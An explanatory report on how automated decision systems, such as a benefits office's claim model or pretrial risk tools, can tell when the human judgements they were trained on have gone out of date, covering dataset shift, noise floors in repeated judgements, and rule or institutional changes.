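# How automated decision systems detect that the human judgements they learned from are out of date

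## What are reference labels, and what makes them out of date?

Many organisations now automate decisions that people used to make, such as whether to remove a post or pay an insurance claim. Developers usually build these systems by collecting past human decisions and fitting a statistical model that reproduces them, rather than writing out the criteria by hand. This method, known as supervised learning, works as long as people would still make the same decisions. But people change their minds, offices change their rules, and staff leave. The model keeps applying the old standard until someone notices and refits it.

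A *reference label* is a recorded human judgement that developers use to train or check a system. It becomes a *stale label* when the people who gave it, or the people now in charge, would no longer give it to the same case.

Suppose a benefits office pays people for earnings lost through illness. For years its caseworkers read each claim and approved or refused it. The office then trained a system on those decisions, and the system now decides most claims alone. Let X be a case, meaning everything in the claimant's file, and Y the human decision to approve or refuse it. The *case mix*, P(X), describes which claims arrive and how often. The *judgement standard*, P(Y|X), is the probability of each decision given the file. It is a probability because two caseworkers can reach different decisions on the same file, and even one caseworker sometimes does so when her standard has not changed.

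### Covariate shift, label shift and concept drift

The case mix, P(X), and the judgement standard, P(Y|X), together determine the joint distribution of cases and decisions, P(X,Y) = P(Y|X)P(X). *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) recommended the term "dataset shift", introduced in an earlier book on the subject, for any difference between this joint distribution in training and in use. This difference can arise in several ways, only some of which make labels out of date.

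*Covariate shift* is a change in the mix of cases while the standard for judging them stays the same. Suppose a factory closes and its salaried workers take part-time jobs with several employers, so the office starts to receive more claims with complicated earnings records. Caseworkers judge these claims as they did before. The system may do badly on them because its training data included few like them, but its training labels are still valid.

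In *label shift*, by contrast, the share of each label changes while the cases that carry a given label look the same as before. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) motivates the idea with medical diagnosis, where the disease causes the symptoms. During an outbreak more people are ill, but each ill person looks much as ill people did before. The benefits office faces label shift if part of its system estimates whether a claimant has influenza. Suppose 80% of claimants with influenza report a cough and 20% of the others do. In summer, when 5% of claimants have influenza, a reported cough means influenza in about 17% of cases (0.04 out of 0.23). In winter, when 30% have it, the figure is about 63% (0.24 out of 0.38). The probability of the label given the file has more than tripled, although neither the illness nor the way anyone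 interprets a cough has changed.

Whether a change counts as label shift depends on what the label records. Moreno-Torres and colleagues separate problems in which the case determines the label from problems in which the label produces the features of the case, as influenza produces a cough. They define label shift, which they call "prior probability shift", only for the second kind. A caseworker's approval does not produce the file she is reading, so a change in the probability of approval for a given file cannot be label shift in their sense. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) adds that, in the special case where the features determine the label with certainty, the label's probability given the features stays the same even under label shift.

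*Concept drift* is a change in the standard of judgement. For example, if caseworkers used to accept an employer's letter as proof of earnings but now require payslips, a file with only a letter would have been approved two years ago but would be refused today. In 2012, Moreno-Torres and colleagues called this the hardest kind of shift that researchers had tackled. They considered the problem impossible to solve at the time if the mix of cases also changed. Khan and Sadaoui (2026), in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, call this combination "mixed drift" and expect it to occur in practice, for instance in card fraud, where customers' spending and fraudsters' tactics change together.

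The standard can also change without any individual changing their mind, because P(Y|X) is an average over whoever is on duty. If half the caseworkers approve 70% of complex claims and the other half approve 30%, the office approves 50%. If some of the lenient caseworkers retire and the rest make up only a quarter of the staff, the figure falls to 40%. The retired caseworkers' labels are then out of date if the system is meant to reflect the judgement of the people now in charge, even though the retirees would still stand by every approval they gave.

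Researchers use the terms "concept drift" and "concept shift" loosely. Khan and Sadaoui apply "concept drift" to any change in the joint distribution, and call a change in P(Y|X) "real drift" and a change in P(X) "virtual drift". Moreno-Torres and colleagues prefer "concept shift" for a change in P(Y|X). According to *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023), a survey of monitoring methods, some authors reserve "concept shift" for abrupt changes and "concept drift" for continuous ones.

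### Why the approval rate is a poor guide

A change in the mix of claims can change an office's overall approval rate even when its caseworkers apply the same standard. An office that wants to know whether its standard has changed will probably look at this rate first. Suppose caseworkers approve 90% of simple claims and 50% of complex ones, and 80% of claims are simple. The overall approval rate is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82%. If the mix changes to half simple and half complex, the rate falls to 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 50% = 70%. A manager who sees this 12-point fall may well conclude that the caseworkers have become stricter, although they still approve the same share of each type of claim.

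The opposite error is easier to miss. If the mix stays at 80/20 but caseworkers now approve 95% of simple claims and only 30% of complex ones, the overall rate is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 30%, which is again 82%.

| Situation | Simple / complex claims | Simple claims approved | Complex claims approved | Overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 80 / 20 | 90% | 50% | 82% |
| Only the case mix changes | 50 / 50 | 90% | 50% | 70% |
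| Only the standard changes | 80 / 20 | 95% | 30% | 82% |
| Both change | 50 / 50 | 98% | 66% | 82% |

Out of 1,000 claims, 800 are simple, and approvals among them rise from 720 to 760. The other 200 are complex, and approvals among them fall from 100 to 60. The two changes cancel, so the total stays at 820. A system that still applies the old standard therefore gets at least 80 of the 1,000 claims wrong by the caseworkers' current standard. With this mix of claims, the total stays the same whenever the approval rate for complex claims moves four times as far as the rate for simple claims, in the opposite direction.

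Label shift could change the share of claims approved, but simple claims would still make up the same proportion of approvals. Here that proportion fell from 88% (72 of every 82) to 64% (45 of every 70) after the mix of claims changed, so the fall in the approval rate to 70% is not label shift.

Reporting approval rates separately for simple and complex claims would reveal the changed standard in this example, because the change happens to follow that division. It would not help if caseworkers had become stricter about missing payslips and more lenient about late filing, and both problems counted as "complex". The rates also have to come from caseworkers' decisions, because the system will go on approving 90% and 50% whatever caseworkers would now decide. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) states more generally that detecting a change in P(Y|X)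 typically requires labelled data.

### How fast a standard changes

That framework defines the width of a drift as the distance between the point where it begins and the point where it is complete. An abrupt change has a width of zero. For example, if head office issues a circular requiring every caseworker to ask for payslips from Monday, all earlier labels that relied on an employer's letter become out of date that day.

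In a gradual change, the old and new standards coexist for a while, and more and more decisions follow the new one. This happens, for example, when an office retrains its teams one after another. Researchers distinguish this from incremental change, in which a single standard moves through intermediate positions. Suppose the approval rate for complex claims falls from 50% to 30% over a year. At midsummer, the office might be approving 40% because half its teams have switched to the new standard, or because every caseworker has become somewhat stricter. The overall approval rate can follow the same curve in both cases, but caseworkers differ more from one another in the gradual case, where some approve 50% and others 30%. The office can tell the two kinds of change apart if it records who made each decision, but not from the decisions alone.

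A recurring change brings back an earlier standard. Suppose caseworkers approve claims more readily every December, when the backlog is largest, and return to normal in January. The December labels are out of date in spring but valid again the following December, so an office that deletes old labels as soon as the standard changes will lose some it needs later. Khan and Sadaoui note that a new concept has to remain stable for some time before anyone can distinguish it from noise. Two weeks of lenient decisions in one December do not establish a new standard, but the same pattern four years in a row might be evidence of a seasonal one.

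### Facts and preferences

So far, this report has treated Y as a decision, but labels come in two broad sorts, and "out of date" means something different for each. When a radiologist marks a scan as showing a tumour, she is estimating a fact, which a biopsy may settle. When someone says which of two answers she prefers, her preference is itself what the developers want to predict, so there is no further fact for her to get right.

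In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) put the distinction in formal terms from survey research and psychological testing. For a factual task, they write the observed label as the true value of the case plus an error made up of the difficulty of the case, the annotator's lasting tendencies, and situational noise such as fatigue. In their example of situational noise, an annotator correctly marks "Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth" as true, then marks it as false on a second trial. For subjective tasks, such as judging whether a comment is hateful, they allow the true value to differ between annotators, so disagreement need not mean that anybody has made a mistake. Plank (2022) had already argued this in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, addressing researchers who treated all variation as noise.

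Suppose a radiologist labelled a tumour scan in 2015 and a second radiologist labels the same scan differently today. If both are answering the same question, at least one label is wrong, and if it is the old one, it was already wrong in 2015. Better evidence about the patient can correct it. A preference label, by contrast, can become out of date without ever having been wrong. If a person chose answer A in 2015 and chooses answer B today, both labels may accurately record what she wanted at the time, and the natural way to check whether the old one still holds is to ask her again.

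Factual labels can go out of date too, because they depend on definitions and other choices that people revise. *Position* (2026), which argues that every ground truth is a human construction, points out that the documentation of ImageNet-1k, a standard collection of labelled images, does not explain enough about how its makers chose the sources, classes and labellers for others to judge whether the labels suit their needs. If doctors change the definition of a disease, an old diagnosis may still be correct by the old definition but no longer show whether the patient has the disease as doctors now define it.

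Most decisions on benefit claims combine questions of fact, such as whether the claimant earned less than the ceiling, with questions of judgement, such as whether her excuse for filing late is reasonable. If the office raises the earnings ceiling from 2,000 to 2,500 a month, a program can find the past refusals that rested only on earnings between those two figures and reverse their labels without consulting anybody. *Provenance Guided Incremental Learning Under Evolving Concept Definitions* (2026) covers this case, in which the revised rule is explicit and its effect on past labels can be worked out by analysis instead of statistical inference. No such calculation exists for a change in what caseworkers find reasonable.

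Collecting only factual labels and letting a program apply the rule can give different results from asking people directly whether the rule was broken. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) compared the two methods using four simple invented codes: a dress code, a school meal policy, a rule about dogs in apartment buildings and a policy for online comments. Each code was tested on 2,000 images or short texts. In one condition, twenty people per item answered factual questions, such as whether a meal was high in sugar, and a program declared a violation if any of three listed features was present. In the other, twenty people per item saw the rule and said whether the item broke it. The share of people whose answers amounted to "violation" differed by about 10 percentage points on average for clothing and comments, and by about 20 for meals and pets. The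 factual questions generally produced more violations. Telling people the context of the factual questions, for example that the clothes were for an office or school, did not remove the gap.

The participants were online crowd workers applying made-up rules, so the size of the gap may not carry over to professional caseworkers. The result still matters for judging whether labels are out of date, because old and new labels are comparable only if people were answering the same question. If the benefits office used to have staff record "approve or refuse" and now has them fill in a checklist from which software derives the decision, its labels could shift by many points even though nobody's standards have changed.

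### Preferences with a date

For labels that record a choice between two options, the usual tool is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which dates from 1952. It gives each option a score, and the chance that people prefer A to B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B)))

Suppose the office also asks its caseworkers which of two draft refusal letters they would rather send, a short plain one or a long one that cites the regulations. If the short letter has a score of 1.2 and the long one 0.4, the difference is 0.8 and caseworkers choose the short letter 69% of the time. If the scores are equal, they choose each letter 50% of the time. Adding the same amount to both scores does not change these percentages.

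The scores in this formula carry no date, so the model treats a choice from five years ago and one from last week as evidence about the same quantity. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, study what this means for language models that developers tune on people's choices between answers. Preferences can move, they note, because new information arrives, because different people answer the questions, or because of social influence and cultural trends. They use a time-dependent version, the dynamic Bradley–Terry model, in which each score belongs to a time t:

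P(A preferred to B at time t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A(t) − s_B(t))))

Suppose the scores of 1.2 and 0.4 belong to 2024, and that by 2026, after several lost appeals, the short letter scores 0.7 and the long one 1.1. The difference is now −0.4, and caseworkers choose the short letter only 40% of the time. An analyst who pools equal numbers of choices from both years and fits the undated model will find the short letter ahead in about 55% of comparisons, a difference of +0.18. That result describes the caseworkers in neither year and favours the wrong letter for 2026. The caseworkers would also seem to have hardly any preference between the letters because, as Son and colleagues put it, changes over time appear in such a dataset as label noise.

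Dating the scores requires an assumption about how much they can change. If they could change by any amount from month to month, a choice made in 2024 would be no evidence about the scores in 2026, and the office would have to start again with no data each time. Son and colleagues therefore assume a limit on the total change in the scores, while allowing a large jump at any one moment.

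## How often do people change their own judgement of the same case?

Suppose a caseworker approved a claim in March and refuses an identical one in June. Her standard may have changed, or she may approve this kind of claim on some days and refuse it on others. One pair of decisions isn't enough to tell which. The office also needs to know how often she reverses herself when her standard hasn't changed, a rate known as the *noise floor*. Only a reversal rate above the noise floor suggests that her old decisions are out of date.

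### Separating noise from change

If a caseworker has a 90% chance of approving a claim and makes each decision independently, two of her decisions on that claim will differ 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the time. If she has a 50% chance of approving it, they will differ 50% of the time. This rate of self-disagreement, the noise floor, therefore depends on the case as well as the person, and an office that measures it on easy claims will underestimate it for hard ones.

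If her chance of approving the claim changes from p₁ to p₂, an old decision and a new one will differ with probability p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁).

| Approval rate then | Approval rate now | Two old decisions differ | Two new decisions differ | An old and a new decision differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 18% | 18% | 18% |
| 90% | 70% | 18% | 42% | 34% |
| 90% | 30% | 18% | 42% | 66% |

Subtracting the average of the two preceding columns from the last column gives the disagreement that comes from the change, which equals (p₁ − p₂)². A fall from 90% to 70% therefore adds only 4 percentage points of disagreement (34 minus 30), which is easy to miss, while a fall from 90% to 30% adds 36.

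The direction of the reversals is more informative. If her approval rate stayed at 90%, she would on average switch 9 out of 100 claims from approval to refusal and 9 from refusal to approval. If it fell to 70%, she would on average switch 27 to refusal and 7 to approval.

These figures hold only if she decides each time without remembering her earlier answer. If she recognises a claim and gives the same answer to be consistent, the measured noise floor will be too low, so researchers usually disguise the repeats.

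### Choosing between kidney patients

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked online participants to make the same moral choices repeatedly over several days. Each choice was between two invented kidney patients, only one of whom could receive the available kidney. Eight features described each patient, including years on the waiting list, life years gained from a transplant, number of dependents and past violent crimes. Each session had 60 pairs and took about 22 minutes, with an average of 45 hours between sessions. Of the 1,410 participants, 404 gave valid answers in at least three sessions and 132 completed all five.

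Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, with the features in a new order and the patients randomly placed left or right. In two of these pairs, one feature favoured one patient and seven favoured the other. In another two, two features favoured each patient and four were equal. In the last two, four features favoured each patient.

The researchers first measured *response stability*, the share of a person's answers to a repeated pair that went to the patient they chose more often. Someone who saw a pair ten times and chose patient A eight times has a stability of 80% and an instability of 20%. Average instability ranged from 6% to 20% across the pairs and was lowest for the two pairs in which seven features favoured the same patient.

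Instability in this sense is lower than the chance that two answers to the same case differ. A person who departs from her usual choice 6% of the time has about an 11% chance of giving two different answers, and at a departure rate of 20% the chance is 32%. The measure also overstates the consistency of the most erratic participants. Someone who tossed a coin at each of ten presentations would score about 62% for consistency on average, rather than 50%, because whichever patient she picked more often would count as her usual choice.

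People's answers were less stable on difficult pairs. The researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each person's answers on the other pairs and treated a pair as more difficult when the two patients' scores were closer. Answers were also less stable when people used more features and, to a lesser extent, when they took longer to answer. Keswani and colleagues conclude that instability is more than random noise. However, the Bradley–Terry model predicts the link with difficulty even for a person whose preferences never change. Two of her answers to the same pair would differ 9% of the time if the scores were 3 apart, and 47% of the time if they were 0.5 apart.

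Response stability also combines answers given minutes apart with answers given days apart, so it cannot separate noise from any real change in judgement in the 6–20%.

### Whether the rule behind the choices changed

*Model stability*, the second measure in the study, uses all 60 answers from a session. The researchers fitted a separate statistical model to each person's answers in each session. They then had the models from two sessions predict the same 10,000 random pairs, counted how often the predictions agreed, and corrected for chance:

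model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two models agree on 80% of pairs and would agree on 50% by chance, model stability is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6.

The further apart two sessions were, the less their models agreed. The paper's text describes this correlation as positive, but the coefficient is −0.12, the figure caption describes it as negative, and only a negative correlation fits the conclusion that agreement declines. Constant noise would not produce such a decline, so this is better evidence of change than response instability is. It is still weak evidence, because a correlation of this size accounts for between 1% and 2% of the variation in ranks. The longest gaps also always include a late session, so people who answered more carelessly towards the end could have produced the same pattern.

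The researchers next divided participants at the median of each measure, which gave four groups.

| Answers to repeated pairs | Models from different sessions | People | Pattern over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied more and more on their most important feature |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | The same, but started with a broader set of features |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Used many features throughout |
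| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Used many features and changed their weights |

Because the cut-offs are medians, about half of the participants count as "unstable" on each measure however consistent they were in absolute terms, so the group sizes do not show how many people changed their minds. The evidence for changing weights in the last group also needs care. The researchers add up the squared changes in the weights from one session to the next. This total can never fall, and it would grow even for someone with a fixed rule, because a model fitted to 60 noisy answers comes out slightly different each time.

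The narrowing in the first two groups has at least two possible explanations. Participants may have got tired and looked only at the feature they cared about most, or they may have worked out what they thought as they went along. Keswani and colleagues note that it is impossible to tell from choices alone which explanation is right, although the answer affects which preference a system should follow.

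### What instability does to a trained model

Keswani and colleagues then trained models to predict each person's choices. With a neural network based on the Bradley–Terry model, the error rate was 0.16 higher on average for the group that was unstable on both measures than for the group that was stable on both. Some of this gap is unavoidable, because if a person departs from her usual choice on a pair 20% of the time, no model can predict her choice on that pair correctly more than 80% of the time on average.

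The researchers also trained a model on one session and tracked its errors through later sessions. If a person's standard and noise stay constant, the error rate should stay flat. For the least stable group, the error rate rose significantly with the number of questions since training for models trained on session 1, 3 or 4, but not for those trained on session 2 (p = 0.06). The increase was modest. If the regression in the paper's appendix uses natural logarithms, it implies an error rate for models trained on session 1 of about 27% at the tenth question and 31% at the two-hundredth.

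This growth in error is the study's best evidence that people's judgements changed by more than random inconsistency would explain, but people would also become harder to predict if they grew more careless. The cases were hypothetical and the participants were members of the public, so doctors who allocate real kidneys might be more or less consistent. Even the people who completed all five sessions took only about eight days, so the study provides little evidence about change over years.

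### An earlier study with more repeats

Several of the same researchers had already run a smaller version with more sessions. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge 60 pairs of kidney patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. They analysed 19 people in a first study and 52 in a second. Every session included the same six pairs, shown once per session in the first study and twice in the second, so a participant in the second study could see the same pair 20 times.

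In the second study, people made their usual choice more than 99% of the time on the three clear-cut pairs and 86% to 88% of the time on the three contested pairs. Misclicks probably explain little of this inconsistency, because participants had to confirm each choice and went back to change it in fewer than 2% of trials. Haste does not seem to explain it either, because on contested pairs people took longer when they departed from their usual choice.

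Disagreement between people is a poor estimate of the noise floor, as one of the contested pairs shows. People chose one patient in 53% of all answers and the other in 47%, but individuals made their own usual choice 86% of the time. Most of the disagreement was therefore between people with fairly settled views.

Researchers can, in principle, measure the noise floor directly by repeating a pair within a session. If two answers from the same session differ in 20% of cases and two answers from different weeks differ in 25%, the extra 5 percentage points are evidence that people's judgements changed. But this study's stability score also pools every presentation, so it cannot separate noise from change.

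In Boerstler and colleagues' second study, models fitted to different sessions of the same person agreed on 80% of all possible pairs on average. As a baseline, the researchers invented a perfectly consistent participant, who always favoured the patient with the longer wait, then the one with more dependents, and so on down a fixed list. Models fitted to this participant's answers agreed on only 89% of pairs, because 60 answers are too few to determine a rule. More than half of the disagreement between session models could therefore arise without any inconsistency.

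The researchers take the remaining gap of 9 points as evidence that people changed how they decided. But their simulated participant made choices without any randomness. A participant with fixed preferences who sometimes wavered on close calls would also have fallen short of 89%, and simulating one would have been a fairer test.

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of chatbot answers again after three days, with their earlier choices hidden. They were less consistent where they had originally found one answer only slightly better, so the researchers tested their models only on strong preferences. Leaving out close calls makes the labels more consistent, but it also removes the cases in which a small change of standard would first appear. As Boerstler and colleagues point out, difficult cases are the most informative about where a person draws the line.

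### Changes within a working day

People's judgements can also shift over a few hours. In *Impact of time of day on radiology image interpretations* (2020), Alshabibi, Suleiman and colleagues studied 197 radiologists who read test sets of mammograms. They measured specificity, the share of normal images that a radiologist correctly calls normal.

| Time of reading | Specificity |
|---|---|
| 08.00–10.00 | 82.74% |
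| 10.00–12.00 | 71.70% |
| 14.00–16.00 | 81.39% |
| 16.00–18.00 | 73.95% |

Each test set had 40 normal and 20 abnormal cases, according to *Reading Mammograms?* (2020), an account of the study in the trade magazine Diagnostic Imaging. The fall in specificity therefore means about 11 false alarms per set in the late morning, compared with 7 in the early morning. The researchers found no significant effect on cancer detection. They suggest that radiologists lowered their threshold for calling an image suspicious in the late morning, which would be a change in the judgement standard rather than a loss of skill. Specificity had recovered by mid-afternoon, so an office that retrained its system on late-morning labels would be fitting it to a shift that lasted a couple of hours.

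The data came from workshops at annual conferences between 2013 and 2017. The comparison seems to be between different radiologists at different hours, since the conference version, *Effect of time of day on radiology image interpretations* (2020), refers to 197 reading assessments, the same as the number of radiologists. People who attended a late-morning workshop may have differed from those who attended an earlier one in ways that the adjustment for experience and training did not capture. The researchers discounted fatigue because nobody was working through a full day.

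The effect appears much smaller in records of ordinary clinical work, at least for a different kind of scan. In *The "Hungry Judge" Effect on Prostate MRI Reporting*, Becker, Woo and colleagues (2024) analysed 35,004 readings by 26 radiologists. On a scale from 1 to 5, average suspicion scores rose by 0.005 per hour, or 0.05 over a ten-hour day. Even that rise may be partly due to which patients had their scans read later in the day.

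In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) examined how individual annotators' accuracy changed over a session, using CIFAR-10H, an existing collection of human labels for small photographs of animals and vehicles. Each of the 2,571 annotators had labelled 200 images in a row. Only 18 annotators (0.7%) were more than 10 percentage points less accurate in the second half than in the first. One was nearly perfect for about 120 images and then deteriorated sharply. Another fell to about 15% accuracy around the middle of the session and then recovered.

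Chance could produce some of these drops. An annotator with a steady accuracy of 95% would lose more than 10 points between halves in fewer than 0.1% of sessions, but one with a steady accuracy of 80% would do so in about 3%. Mou and colleagues rule out harder images as the cause because other annotators remained accurate on the same ones. Nine of the 18 had passed the dataset's attention checks, so these checks do not reliably catch annotators whose labels get worse partway through. The photographs have correct answers, so the drops are errors and are not evidence that anyone had adopted a new standard.

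### Professionals, and gaps of months

Trained professionals also change their judgements of real material. In *Training on PD-L1 scoring in non-small cell lung cancer*, pathologists on a training programme judged 15 tumour samples on two consecutive days, deciding whether the share of cells carrying a certain protein exceeded a cut-off. Across 4,441 repeated assessments, they changed their answer in 4.1% of cases with a cut-off of 1% and in 8.6% with a cut-off of 50%. At the lower cut-off, 107 answers went from positive to negative and 73 from negative to positive. Noise alone should produce roughly equal numbers of changes in each direction, so the course may have made some pathologists slightly stricter, although the net shift was under 1% of all assessments.

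Over longer gaps, the type of case still makes a large difference. *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* cites earlier work in which pathologists re-read breast biopsies they had diagnosed six months before. They agreed with themselves on 92% of invasive cancers, 84% of cancers still confined to the milk ducts, and only 53% of benign samples with abnormal cells. These figures alone don't show how much of the disagreement would have appeared the next day.

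Several recent studies have asked people to repeat subjective judgements, and their results are similarly hard to interpret. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) had 63 participants rate the same research idea in two waves. The reliability of their ratings was 0.586, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. The average rating rose by 0.44 points on a scale from 0 to 10, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.12 to 1.01, so there may have been no overall shift. This comparison doesn't establish the drift described in the title, because unreliable ratings around an unchanged standard would give much the same result.

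People may also change their judgements because they learn from the work. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) compared how people labelled social influence techniques before and after a long annotation job. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement with their own earlier labels averaged 0.44. Experts scored 0.51 and non-experts 0.39. The researchers point out that perfect self-agreement would have ruled out any gain in competence. An office that treated all of this disagreement as noise would set its noise floor too high and could overlook real changes.

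Studies of single annotators suggest that judgements can change over months in a patterned way. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), one person re-rated AI-generated images after six months, and agreement with the first round was a moderate 0.54 on a scale of the same kind. After examining the changed ratings, the researchers attributed them to the annotator's shifting sensitivity to errors of representation rather than to ambiguous images. In Shvets's *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (2026), an expert reader divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labelled what each segment does in the story. Months later, the reader divided the texts in much the same places but labelled the segments differently. The labels followed a similar order in both readings but began one step apart, which random mistakes would be unlikely to produce.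 Each study had only one annotator, so neither shows how common such patterns are.

People's general principles seem to be more stable than their individual ratings. *PRISM-X* (2026) followed up with 530 people who had described in their own words, about 22 months earlier, how an AI system should behave. Each person was shown their old description, and 92% agreed that it still represented their preferences. Seeing the old description may have led some people to endorse it simply because it sounded reasonable.

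Ratings in the original project, PRISM, look less settled. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined cases in which the same person had scored identical chatbot answers differently. One annotator scored the same neutral answer about a celebrity's merits as a role model 87 and then 54. The researchers classified 44 inconsistencies and judged only one to be a genuine change of preference. They selected these cases for being inconsistent, so the figures do not show how often inconsistency occurs. They add that more widely used datasets rarely have the same person rate the same answer twice, so developers who train on them cannot use the data to estimate how much one person's ratings of the same answer vary.

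## How do rules, institutions and shared standards change the labels?

A single annotator may reverse a judgement because she is tired, inconsistent or newly persuaded. When a whole office starts to decide differently, the cause is usually something its members share, such as a rewritten rule, a reformed institution, new staff or a redesigned form. Sometimes the standard loosens without anyone deciding to change it, because each person adjusts to what the others do.

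An announced change has a date and usually a written text, so an organisation can work out which of its old labels are affected. If a change is not announced, the organisation first has to discover that it happened.

### A rewritten rule

In 2017 the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association lowered the blood pressure threshold for diagnosing hypertension from 140/90 to 130/80. About 32% of American adults had hypertension by the old definition and about 46% by the new one. The correct label changed for roughly 14 in every 100 adults, although their health did not. A hospital that kept the readings can correct its old records with a short program, as the benefits office could when it raised its earnings ceiling.

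Few rule changes are easy to apply to old labels. On 7 January 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, loosened its policy on hateful content to allow, among other things, allegations of mental illness based on gender or sexual orientation. A 2024 decision to remove such a post is now a stale label, but a decision to remove a threat of violence is not. If an archive records both only as "removed", someone has to reread the posts to find the stale labels.

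Meta also estimated that one or two of every ten removals it was making at the time, across all its policies, might have been mistakes under the old rules. If archived removals contain mistakes at that rate, comparing them with the new policy would turn up both those mistakes and the labels that the policy change overturned. An analyst who counted both as evidence of a changed standard would overestimate the change.

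*Best Practices for Managing Data Annotation Projects* (Tseng, Stent and Maida, 2020) distinguishes two kinds of revision to labelling instructions. It draws on advice from more than 30 experienced project managers at Bloomberg, the financial information company. An "update" only clarifies the instructions or adds examples, so earlier labels should remain valid. A "modification" alters or contradicts the existing instructions and so affects the validity of earlier labels. For the benefits office, adding a picture of a typical payslip to its manual would be an update, while ceasing to accept employers' letters would be a modification.

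Tseng and colleagues want everyone responsible for a project to approve a modification explicitly, because somebody will then have to review, correct or discard old labels. Suppose 1,200 of the benefits office's 10,000 archived decisions are approvals that relied on an employer's letter alone, which the office no longer accepts. Retraining on the whole archive would teach the system the abandoned rule, while deleting the archive would discard 8,800 labels that are still good. If caseworkers recorded why they approved each claim, the office can search for the 1,200 approvals. Otherwise, somebody has to reread every approval to find them.

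The guide also recommends putting the date a change takes effect in the instructions and in their file name, so that managers can tell which labels may need correcting. But the date on a circular may differ from the date people start to follow it. If half the caseworkers switch to payslips at once and the other half take a month, about 200 of the 400 affected claims decided in the month after the official date will still follow the old rule. Tseng and colleagues warn against annotators keeping their own copies of the instructions and working from an outdated version, which is one cause of such delays.

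### A reformed institution

Many American courts use statistical tools to estimate whether a person released before trial will return for hearings. Developers fit these tools to records of past defendants. *Danger Ahead*, a 2018 article on bail reform by John Logan Koepke and David Robinson, argued that reforms would make such records misleading. If a court starts sending reminders, for example, fewer people will miss their hearings, but a tool fitted to earlier years will keep forecasting the old level of risk. Koepke and Robinson called these forecasts "zombie predictions".

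Missed hearings pose the same difficulty as a changed judgement standard, because a person with the same file now has a different probability of missing a hearing. This is true even though a missed hearing is an event, while most labels in this report are judgements, and the old records remain accurate about the years they describe.

Two research teams developed the current version of New York City's assessment from more than 1.6 million arrests made between 2009 and 2015, according to the New York City Criminal Justice Agency, which runs it. The agency introduced this version shortly before a state bail reform took effect on 1 January 2020. The Vera Institute of Justice (2023), an advocacy group, notes that the reform required courts to remind people of their hearings. According to its summary of state data, the rate of missed court dates in the city fell from 15% in 2019 to 9% in 2021.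 That period includes the pandemic, and the rate outside the city rose from 17% to 18%, so the fall can't be attributed to the reminders alone.

Whatever caused it, a fall of that size would make old risk forecasts too high. If everyone's risk fell in the same proportion, people with a forecast risk of 20% would miss court 12% of the time. The tool would still rank people correctly, because a proportional fall doesn't change their order. A study that checks only the ranking would therefore not detect the error.

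Data Collaborative for Justice (2025) reports that two validation studies, one using New York cases from 2014 and the other using cases from 2022 and 2023, found the assessment effective at predicting who would return to court. The second result is good evidence that the pre-reform data still help to distinguish people who return from people who don't. It doesn't by itself rule out zombie predictions, which concern the level of risk.

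The same limit applies to a more widely used tool, the Public Safety Assessment. The Center for Effective Public Policy's *The Public Safety Assessment* (2020) cites validation studies in New Jersey, New Mexico, North Carolina and Texas, and reports that people with higher scores had lower rates of success in all of them. The same pattern would appear even if every forecast were twice as high as it should be.

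New York's assessment makes the level of risk easy to correct because it uses a separate table to convert each person's score into a return rate. Each person starts with 25 points and loses some for each of eight factors, such as recent warrants or having no phone number. In the agency's *Guide to Pretrial Release Assessment* (2026), 93 of every 100 people with a score of 23 or 24 return for all their hearings, compared with 30 of every 100 with a score of 3 or less. The agency announced in *Updating the Data* (2026) that it had updated the return rates that March, but according to its guide, the choice of factors still rests on the analysis of 1.6 million cases. Updating the rates corrects forecasts that have become uniformly too high or too low, but it can't help if a factor no longer helps predict whether people return.

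Colorado's experience was different. Terranova and Ward (2020), in *Colorado Pretrial Assessment Tool Validation Project*, tested a tool from 2012 on 3,386 cases from 2015 and 2016. The tool places people in four risk categories, and its developers had published the court attendance rate for each. Applying those rates to the mix of categories in the later cases gives the number of missed hearings a court using the tool would have expected.

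| Risk category | Share of cases, 2015–16 | Missed court in the original data | Expected to miss court, per 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 11.1% | 5% | 0.6 |
| 2 | 36.9% | 15% | 5.5 |
| 3 | 29.3% | 23% | 6.7 |
| 4 (highest) | 22.8% | 49% | 11.2 |
| All | 100% | | 24.0 |

In fact 30 of every 100 missed a hearing. The old data therefore seem to have understated the risk, the opposite of what Koepke and Robinson feared. The comparison is rough, because the two samples came from different sets of counties and a missed hearing may have been defined differently in each.

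The tool also ranked people poorly. Terranova and Ward measured this with the *area under the curve* (AUC), the chance that the tool gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen person who fails than to one who doesn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The tool's AUC was 0.58 for any failure, meaning a new arrest or a missed hearing, and 0.54 for missed hearings alone.

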